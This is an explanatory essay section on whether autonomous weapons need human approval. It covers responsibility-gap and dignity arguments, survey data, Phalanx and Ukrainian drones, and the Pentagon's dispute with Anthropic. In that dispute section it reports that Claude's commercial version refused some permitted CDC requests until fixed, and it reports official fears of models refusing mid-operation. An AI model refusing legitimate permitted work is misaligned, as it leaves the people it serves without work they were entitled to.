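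The commander with the twitching robot could regain her confidence too. Each month without an uncommanded movement roughly halves the odds that her robot is a rushed one, so after six clean months the chance would be about 8%, slightly below her starting estimate. But those months count only if the robot is driving around with its turret in use. If she leaves it behind sandbags with the turret switched off, she will learn nothing, because a rushed robot and a sound one will look the same. She would do better to run it every day on a fenced range with an empty gun.

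## Would a reliable machine end the demand for human control?

Suppose the twitching robot does well on its fenced range and for years afterwards. Its commander knows how often it errs and in what conditions, and it errs less often than her soldiers. Most practical objections to letting it fire by itself would weaken. But some objections don't depend on the error rate. They concern who answers for a wrongful death, what the law requires of people who plan attacks, and whether a machine may kill a person at all.

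### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may kill in war only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths.
2. When an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, the candidates are the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
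3. The designers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits and its behaviour was beyond their control.
4. The officer is not responsible for a choice that she could neither control nor predict.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, so the army should not use the weapon.

None of these steps depends on how often the weapon errs. Sparrow was writing about machines with sophisticated artificial intelligence, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons. His argument would probably not apply to an airfield gun that follows simple rules.

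The step about the officer is the easiest to attack, because people are responsible for the risks they take as well as the results they control. Suppose the airfield gun mistakes helicopters for drones when the sun is low. If the manufacturer's engineers know this and keep quiet, they are to blame for any resulting crash. If they warn the commander and she runs the gun at dusk anyway, she is to blame. If the defence ministry skipped the trials that would have revealed the flaw, its officials share the blame.

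The state can also pay for the damage without proof that any individual committed a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

Heller defends a legal version of this reply. Anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime, or who knows that one is virtually certain to result, is criminally responsible. Under customary international law, recklessness is sometimes enough. Critics worry that programmers, commanders, manufacturers and politicians will all blame one another. Heller answers that having many people involved can help a prosecutor, who needs to find only one who knew about the danger. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen, and the programmer who tested it knew this could happen, though the officer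 who activated it did not.

Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. That charge looks doubtful, since aiding a crime normally requires someone else to commit it, and in his example the officer did not. A prosecutor might have a stronger case arguing that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer. Either way, the example shows that someone can be at fault even when the person who switched on the weapon is innocent.

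### When nobody could have known

The reply works only for risks that somebody could foresee. If the engineers, the testers and the commander all did their jobs properly and still did not know about the low-sun flaw, it is hard to say what any of them should have done differently. Heller accepts that no one is criminally responsible in such a case.

Heller points out that soldiers also make errors that cannot be punished as war crimes. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Heller therefore asks whether machines would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

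The answer can depend on whether one compares numbers or percentages. Suppose an army's soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a year, 20 through crimes that a court could punish and 80 through honest mistakes. Machines doing the same work would wrongly kill 40, and a court could punish somebody for only 2 of those deaths. The number of deaths for which no one can be punished falls from 80 to 38, but their share rises from 80% to 95%. The machines do better on Heller's test. A critic who wants someone to be answerable for each wrongful killing may still object to the higher share, though that would be an odd reason to prefer 60 more deaths.

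A better answer from Sparrow's defenders is that responsibility covers more than criminal guilt. Ray Ramos committed no crime when he let his Rangers fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan, but he could later explain why he gave the order, and others could judge his reasons. If a machine makes an unforeseeable mistake, an inquiry may find the cause but no person whose decision it can judge in that way.

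The rules on command responsibility also fit machines badly. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty if she should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This standard is unusually strict because it covers commanders who did not know, but it applies only if their subordinates committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. A commander who should have noticed a deadly flaw in her machines may therefore not have committed any international crime.

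Heller's comparison with honest mistakes does not account for this difference. The difference matters less than it might seem, because machines would not murder prisoners out of hatred, and an army can discipline a negligent officer under its own military law. Governments could also make it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues say in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the main problem with unpredictable weapons is that people can't properly assess whether using one will break the law. They think the Red Cross's proposed ban on such weapons would be hard to apply, because weapons range from almost wholly predictable to very unpredictable, with no obvious place to draw the line. They would also consider the possible harm, and might accept a highly unpredictable weapon that could do very little damage.

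A commander can be answerable for a gun's shots without predicting each one. If she knows how often the gun errs, she can decide whether that risk is acceptable near a village, much as an artillery officer allows for shells that land wide. Others can then judge her decision. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because she can't make that decision about a gun that errs once in a million engagements for reasons nobody understands.

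### Duties before an attack

The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding.

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 57, on precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible steps to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

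None of these rules mentions a person at the moment of firing. Planners can do much of what the rules require before launch, and armed forces have long used weapons that depend on such planning. Heller's examples include the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which a helicopter crew can release to seek any submarine within range. Soldiers also fire barrages across an area without aiming at anyone in particular. The Red Cross argued in 2018 that the user of an autonomous weapon does not apply her intent to each specific attack, and Heller replies that the same objection would apply to the torpedo and the barrage.

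He also thinks critics exaggerate how much human understanding it takes to distinguish lawful targets from protected people. An enemy soldier in uniform is normally a lawful target whatever he is thinking, so a machine may only have to recognize the uniform. This argument is reasonable for two armies facing each other in open country, but much weaker when fighters wear ordinary clothes. Even a soldier in uniform becomes protected once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

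Planners have more difficulty with time, because the number of civilians near a target can change after the attack begins. Heller imagines a soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby. Dozens more arrive while the rocket is in the air. The soldier has committed no crime, because he judged the attack on what he could know. But his rocket flies for only minutes, whereas a Harpy circles for hours, and by the end its operator may know very little about who is below it.

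On this reading, the law requires the planners' judgement to remain sound until the weapon strikes, but does not always require a person to approve the shot. Planners can ensure this with a short mission, an area that civilians cannot enter, or an operator who watches and can call off the attack. A lawyer who treated each engagement as a separate attack would require someone to assess each one. Human judgement at the moment of firing adds little for a torpedo in an empty ocean, but in a city it may be the only practical way to meet the legal duties, unless a machine can make these assessments itself.

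If a machine is reliable enough, the law might even count against keeping a human in control. Heller argues that the duty of constant care would require a state to use autonomous weapons instead of soldiers if this would reduce civilian casualties. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings and a leading critic of the weapons, accepted that there could be such an obligation if machines complied with the law better than humans.

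Planning protects civilians only if people do it, and software is taking over parts of it too. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models, which can break a goal into steps, collect information and revise their own plans. In her example, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent searches the sensor data, finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and names a truck. It may also send another sensor to look again, or choose which of two conflicting reports to rely on, without asking anyone.

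The commander still decides whether to attack, but the agent has already chosen what to look for and what to ignore. Davidovic concludes that the commander's judgement then has too little effect to meet the standards under discussion in the UN talks and at REAIM, a separate series of international meetings on military AI. Those standards call for human judgement when a weapon is deployed or beforehand, which is the stage that such agents would change. She admits that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with these agents, and finds no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice uses a language model for this purpose.

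Staff officers have always filtered information for their commanders, so some of this loss of control is not new. But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and get an answer from someone who also bears responsibility. Davidovic's conclusion depends on the premise that ethical use of these weapons requires human judgement. Someone who cares only about results could let the agent choose if it chose better.

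### The dignity argument

Heyns argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. In his view, a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force, because otherwise killing becomes a mechanical process. The scholars Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly object that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point.

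Heller replies that people choose which kinds of target the machine will attack and it carries out their instructions, so it does not decide anything in the sense that troubles Heyns. He adds that ordinary warfare is already impersonal. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not know whom it is killing, and most American drone strikes, he says, have been "signature strikes" on unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern. If killing people anonymously violates their dignity, these attacks do so too.

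That shows that objecting only to robots is inconsistent, but it does not refute the argument. A critic can accept the comparison and conclude that signature strikes are wrong as well. She can also reply that a person who sees the target may decide to spare him even though killing him would be lawful, for example because he is very young or is running away. The airfield gun would make such an exception only if somebody had programmed it in advance. Heller answers that if enough soldiers spared lawful targets, their side would lose, which would be bad if that side were defending itself against aggression.

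Some critics say victims would rather a person killed them. Heller doubts it, because someone hit by a missile from far away cannot tell whether a human fired it, and someone facing a bayonet might well prefer an accurate machine that kills at once. A machine also would not target that person because of race or religion.

Another version is that killing should weigh on somebody's conscience. Heller observes that soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive, and quotes a drone operator who compared remote combat to a video game. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon might feel the burden more than that operator did. These are good replies to a romantic picture of soldiers, but a few callous remarks cannot show how most people feel about having killed.

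Heller concedes that "there is no way to rebut" objections that would hold even if autonomous weapons saved lives, because people either accept the premises or don't. Sparrow himself later acknowledged that if these weapons killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be a strong case for using them, whatever the other ethical concerns.

The dignity argument applies only to weapons that attack people, though its supporters sometimes suggest it applies more broadly. It gives no reason to have a soldier approve each shot at an incoming rocket or an unmanned drone.

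### The supervisor as a crumple zone

An army that worries about responsibility can appoint someone to approve each target and call her responsible. She may then be unfairly blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

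An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director over the loss of Nathan White's jet, although by Hawley's account the order was only to make launchers ready. The accident nearly produced a scapegoat, but Central Command then disciplined nobody, so no one was held to account.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a fictional commander in this position in 2026. An AI system supplied by an allied country recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff she has never met spent sixteen hours building the file. She has ninety seconds to authorize the strike, and her legal officer has thirty seconds to advise her. Australian law holds her responsible for the decision, but published Australian doctrine does not yet specify how she should check an AI recommendation. The strike goes well, mostly because she invents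 a sensible procedure on the spot.

The Cove suggests that units write such procedures beforehand. Before authorizing a strike, a commander would name the model, its confidence and the source of its data, and a second person would have to agree to riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Thirty seconds for all five would leave six seconds for each. The records may be more useful than the questions, because an inquiry could see what information the commander had in front of her and who had prepared it.

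Blaming the supervisor is fair only if she had the knowledge, time and authority to act differently, which are also the conditions for meaningful human control. A more reliable machine can make her position worse. If it is wrong once in several years, she will have had almost no practice at spotting its errors, and her superiors will find it easier to believe she was careless than that the machine failed.

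### Opinion in nine countries

Commanders also answer to the public, and governments may want a human in the loop because voters expect one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, recruited from online panels run by the polling company Ipsos between 28 January and 2 March 2026.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The three non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that machines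 should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Analyse satellite images | Suggest attack options | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Agree machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
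| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

People minded autonomy mainly when it was lethal. Average support across the nine countries was about 0.4 points lower for a system that carries out attacks by itself than for software that suggests them. It was less than 0.1 points lower for drones that jam communications by themselves than for software that recommends evacuation routes. The comparison is rough because the descriptions differ in other ways too.

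The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Germans agreed very strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet on average they rated a system that destroys enemy units by itself slightly above the midpoint. Perhaps some of them pictured the system shooting at missiles or empty vehicles, or thought that a commander who switches on a defensive weapon is in control of it. People also readily agree with a broad moral statement before they have to apply it to a case.

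The averages probably overstate support a little. In France 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China, and across the survey people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated. According to Jungherr and colleagues, people who scored one standard deviation higher on those objections rated the autonomous lethal system 0.17 points lower, but the six uses together only 0.02 points lower. People who rated AI's benefit to society higher by a similar margin rated the lethal system 0.74 points higher.

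The survey did not tell people how accurate any of the systems were, so it cannot show whether a more accurate system would change their minds. Earlier research cited by Jungherr and colleagues found that some opponents had a moral objection to removing people from the decision, while others would judge the weapons by their results. The survey also did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

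### What better performance would change

If autonomous weapons erred less often, the legal argument for human control at the moment of firing would weaken more than the other arguments, and could eventually become an argument against it. There would also be fewer deaths for which no one is held responsible. But to hold someone fairly responsible for the remaining deaths, an army would have to understand when and why its weapons still fail, and tell the commander before she uses them.

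Greater reliability would not weaken the dignity argument, because Heyns already granted that the machine could be accurate. The risk of scapegoating would also remain, and might grow if armies kept a nominal supervisor for a machine that almost never needed one.

A reliable machine would strengthen the argument against autonomous weapons that Heller considers most persuasive, which is that they make war easier to start. He argues that a democratic government faces less resistance at home when it risks fewer of its own soldiers, and that weapons which also killed fewer civilians would reduce that resistance further. Keeping a human in the loop would not solve this problem, because approving every shot from a base far from the fighting puts an operator in no additional danger.

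## When do militaries take the human out of the loop?

Militaries no longer require human approval in some kinds of combat, mostly where approval would come too late or could not reach the weapon. Keeping a human in the loop requires time, trained people and a working communications link, and commanders weigh those requirements against the risk of letting the machine act alone.

### What an approval costs

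Suppose a warship's radar picks up a missile skimming the waves 24 km away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile will arrive in 80 seconds. If the ship's gun needs the last 20 seconds to aim and fire, the operator has 60 seconds to decide. If she takes 10 seconds per missile, she can approve six shots. If an enemy sends ten missiles at once, four will get through because she has no time to approve shots at them, even if the gun never misses.

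In general, if *T* is the warning time, *e* the time the weapon needs and *a* the time one approval takes, then *k* operators can approve at most

*N* = *k*(*T* − *e*)/*a*

engagements, provided that at least one approval fits into the time available. A second operator would raise the ship's limit from 6 to 12. But a missile that flew three times as fast would arrive in about 27 seconds, leaving less than 7 seconds for a decision that takes 10. The ship could have a hundred operators and none of them would finish in time.

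An operator sitting beside a gun needs only a cable to control it. The pilot of a drone 20 km away needs one radio signal for video and another for commands, and an enemy can jam either. The drone must then act without the pilot, and it might turn back, carry on or crash.

Human approval also requires trained operators, and an army at war may not have enough of them. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army with 100 drones in the air needs 100 trained pilots. It can use less experienced soldiers, but the Patriot crews of 2003 showed that an ill-prepared operator may add little.

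Commanders can reduce all three drawbacks by making one decision cover more shots. An order to fire at anything that comes from the north in the next ten minutes is also a human decision, and it takes no longer to make for ten missiles than for one.

### Guns that defend ships

Since the 1980s, navies have used Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar that shoots down missiles close to a ship. As Horowitz explained to Schneider, when too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that finds and shoots at them by itself. She is then on the loop, meaning she can stop the gun but doesn't approve each shot. If the missiles are seconds away, she is in practice out of the loop.

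The danger of waiting for a person to approve firing became clear in 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark and killed 37 of its crew. The frigate's Phalanx, a gun that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, was on standby and never fired. The crew made other mistakes, so the automatic mode might not have stopped the missiles.

Phalanx has a narrow task, which makes the risk easier to accept. The gun looks for objects that approach the ship fast on a threatening course, and few civilian objects do that. Its task doesn't involve judging whether someone is surrendering or what a building is for. Its range is only about a mile, so it can do little damage unless friendly ships or aircraft are close. When it fires by mistake, it usually hits a piece of equipment, while a missile it fails to stop can kill dozens of sailors. The Pentagon exempts such supervised defences from senior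 review for similar reasons.

Automatic mode carries some risk. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse a missile's radar. A Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died, and navies kept the automatic mode.

The argument for Patriot's automatic mode was also that missiles arrive too fast for people to respond, but Patriot reaches much farther, into airspace full of friendly jets. A short warning time is therefore a good reason to automate a defence only if its operators can keep other people and aircraft out of its way.

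### The last kilometre in Ukraine

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Both armies work hard to jam them. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera, so she loses control if the signal fails as the drone approaches its target.

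Horowitz describes two ways around jamming. Some Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which the enemy cannot jam. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, unless somebody cuts it. Other drones carry software that takes over if the link fails in the last kilometre. Ukrainian units evidently did not set out to remove the pilot, since they also use cables to keep the pilot in control.

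How much the pilot still chooses depends on the software. In the simplest version, she marks a vehicle on her screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at that shape. She has selected the individual target, so the drone is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. In the version Horowitz describes, the software may also hold a library of the kinds of target it is allowed to hit. If the pilot has already picked out a vehicle when the link fails, the library only helps the drone keep tracking it. If she has not, the software selects the target and the drone is autonomous, though an observer on the ground could not tell the two cases apart.

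A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. The pilot saw the target area half a minute before the explosion, and the drone has one warhead, so it can do far less damage on its own than a Harpy circling for hours. But if a child runs into the road in that time, the pilot cannot turn the drone away.

Autonomous guidance may make drone attacks much more likely to succeed. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that it raised the share of successful attacks from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of about seven. Her figures don't come from a trial that flew drones with and without the guidance under the same jamming, and neither army appears to have published one. RUSI put the share of small drones reaching their targets at 20% to 40%, higher than Bondar's starting point, but didn't separate drones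 with guidance software from those without it. Measured from RUSI's figure, the success rate would still roughly double or more.

Neither estimate counts the drones that hit the wrong vehicle. But once the link has failed, the pilot can no longer guide the drone, and without the software it will probably crash in a field. The software can therefore be useful even if it recognizes vehicles less well than a pilot does. The commander still has to consider who else is within a kilometre of the target.

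### Orbital interceptors and the April 2026 doctrine

American officials now apply the argument from speed to weapons that do not exist yet. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has applied it to Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump wants to build partly in orbit. According to Pirate Wires, he said a space-based interceptor would have 90 seconds to see, target and shoot at a missile flying at five times the speed of sound. Nobody can station people in orbit to do that, so he thinks the system has to be automated.

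In The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, Michael calls such a counterattack "low-risk because it's in space". An interceptor would endanger few bystanders there, but it could cause the kind of crisis that worries Scharre if it mistook a rival's satellite launch for a missile attack. Ninety seconds is also longer than the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado, so the time limit alone does not rule out a supervisor on the ground with a stop button. She might not be able to help, though, since Michael also doubts that a human operator could identify the target by eye.

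Beyond missile defence, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that sets out how American forces decide what to attack. According to the Bloomberg story in NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

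The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop covers only the present, so it does not contradict the doctrine. But the doctrine counts a human as in the loop if she "initiated" the action, which includes an officer who launches a Harpy without approving any of the individual targets. If the Pentagon used the phrase in the same sense, its assurance does not mean that a human approves each target.

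The drafters also warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight and write that automation does not replace human thinking. They call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but do not supply any.

The argument from speed is weaker here than for Phalanx. A ship has to fire before the missile hits, while an air force choosing buildings to bomb can mostly set its own deadline. Some targets are fleeting, such as a rocket launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, but even then a one-minute review uses only a tenth of the time. Staff are likely to be scarcer than time. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that large language models could let the US military process five times as many targets a day. A headquarters that did so would need five times as many reviewers, or its reviewers could spend only a fifth as long on each target.

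More automation could also improve the human check. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped software would compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. That would give reviewers some of the outside evidence they often lack.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war with Iran but said that humans made the final decisions. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said the Pentagon is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

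### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public dispute over these questions was between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the terms of a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

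Anthropic's case against fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that they may prove critical for national defence and that the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine are vital, but that today's most advanced AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on making the models more reliable. In an earlier e-mail to Michael, he had based the limits on what Anthropic knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

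The Pentagon's argument was mostly about who should decide. Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called his concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and if each supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander might have to check contracts before firing. Anthropic agreed that the armed forces make military decisions, and described its limits as conditions on what it would sell.

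Michael also made an argument about reliability. He told Fortune (2026) he feared that software would stop in the middle of a fight because "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened," leaving American troops at risk. Amodei was worried instead that a weapon would attack when it should not.

Michael's fear was partly mistaken. In a March 2026 memorandum, he claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence of this. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. The government later conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. But a model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone interfering. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease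 Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military used a different version, which the department could test for refusals before using it.

Michael has also said that Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If so, a 90-second interception would have had to wait for a phone call to Anthropic. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions.

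Horowitz thinks the quarrel was needless. He says Anthropic is probably right that large language models are unsuited to controlling weapons, which is why the Pentagon wasn't using them for that and "wasn't talking about doing it". Software that looks for tanks from a drone is usually a much narrower program, trained on pictures of tanks. He also complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar lack of agreement about "autonomous weapons". It is unclear whether a supervised Phalanx would count under Amodei's definition.

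Michael's account only partly matches Horowitz's. Michael says the dispute followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, and The Republic quotes him as wanting a "reliable, steady partner" for future work on autonomy. Even if the Pentagon had no plan to let Claude fire weapons in 2026, it may have wanted to avoid a contract that would prevent it later. Anthropic had also sought weapons work itself. Manson reports that it had applied to work on drone swarms that people control by voice.

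Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. Anthropic refused. That day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with it. He signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

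Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority made the same argument about refusals as Michael, citing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

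On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the second designation still stands.

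The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders would rather lose a supplier they praised than sign a contract that requires a human in the loop. We can learn little about the technology from it, because neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely run a weapon. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have warned the appeals court that its ruling will discourage other AI developers from setting limits.

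### Does competition force people out?

Many people in the field expect rivalry between states to end human approval, regardless of what anyone prefers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that experts thought faster data processing and direct links between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially once armies used drones in swarms. China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed an American-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI. Michael points to competition with China, and the British minister Al Carns similarly points to what Britain's adversaries will do.

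The main reply, from Horowitz, is that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". An army that rushed a weapon into service and then lost a battalion to it would gain no advantage over its rival. Armed forces sometimes act on this concern about reliability, as the Americans did with SWORDS and Patriot.

Whether a military gains by dropping human approval depends on how often its weapons fail. Suppose two equal navies each win half their battles while their operators approve every shot. One of them drops approval. Its faster fire would let it win 60% of battles in which its weapons work properly, but in a share *s* of all battles, a flaw shared across its weapons makes them fire on its own ships, and it loses. It wins 0.6 × (1 − *s*) of its battles overall, which is more than half as long as *s* is below one in six. If the flaw appeared in one battle out of ten, the navy would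 still win 54%.

The other navy then has the same reason to stop requiring human approval. Once both have stopped, each wins half its battles again, but in 19% of battles at least one fleet fires on itself. Both navies would be better off if they had kept their operators, but neither gains by being the only one to bring them back. The numbers are invented and cover only victories, while an admiral would also consider sailors' deaths. But the example shows that a weapon can endanger its own side and still give that side an advantage.

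The reply also works only if commanders know roughly what *s* is, and they usually don't for rare shared flaws. A government that fears its rival is ahead will be tempted to underestimate *s*.

The incentive Horowitz describes protects an army's own soldiers much better than it protects civilians. When a drone mistakes a family car for a troop carrier, the army loses only a warhead and may never learn of the mistake. Commanders who care only about winning will fix faults that kill their own soldiers, but may not fix one that kills civilians. Armies also have reasons to avoid killing civilians that don't come from competition, such as the law, their own morals and the support of allies.

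Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch disputes that competition leaves governments no choice. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she notes that states agreed on treaties against landmines and cluster munitions without some major military powers, and says those powers eventually followed the new norms. But Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they fear an invasion.

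A ban on weapons that fire without approval would be harder to check than a ban on mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that autonomy is already part of nearly every new American drone, ship and aircraft. On many weapons, changing a setting could move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. A navy could keep its operators in the loop in peacetime, show this to inspectors, and change the setting when a war starts.
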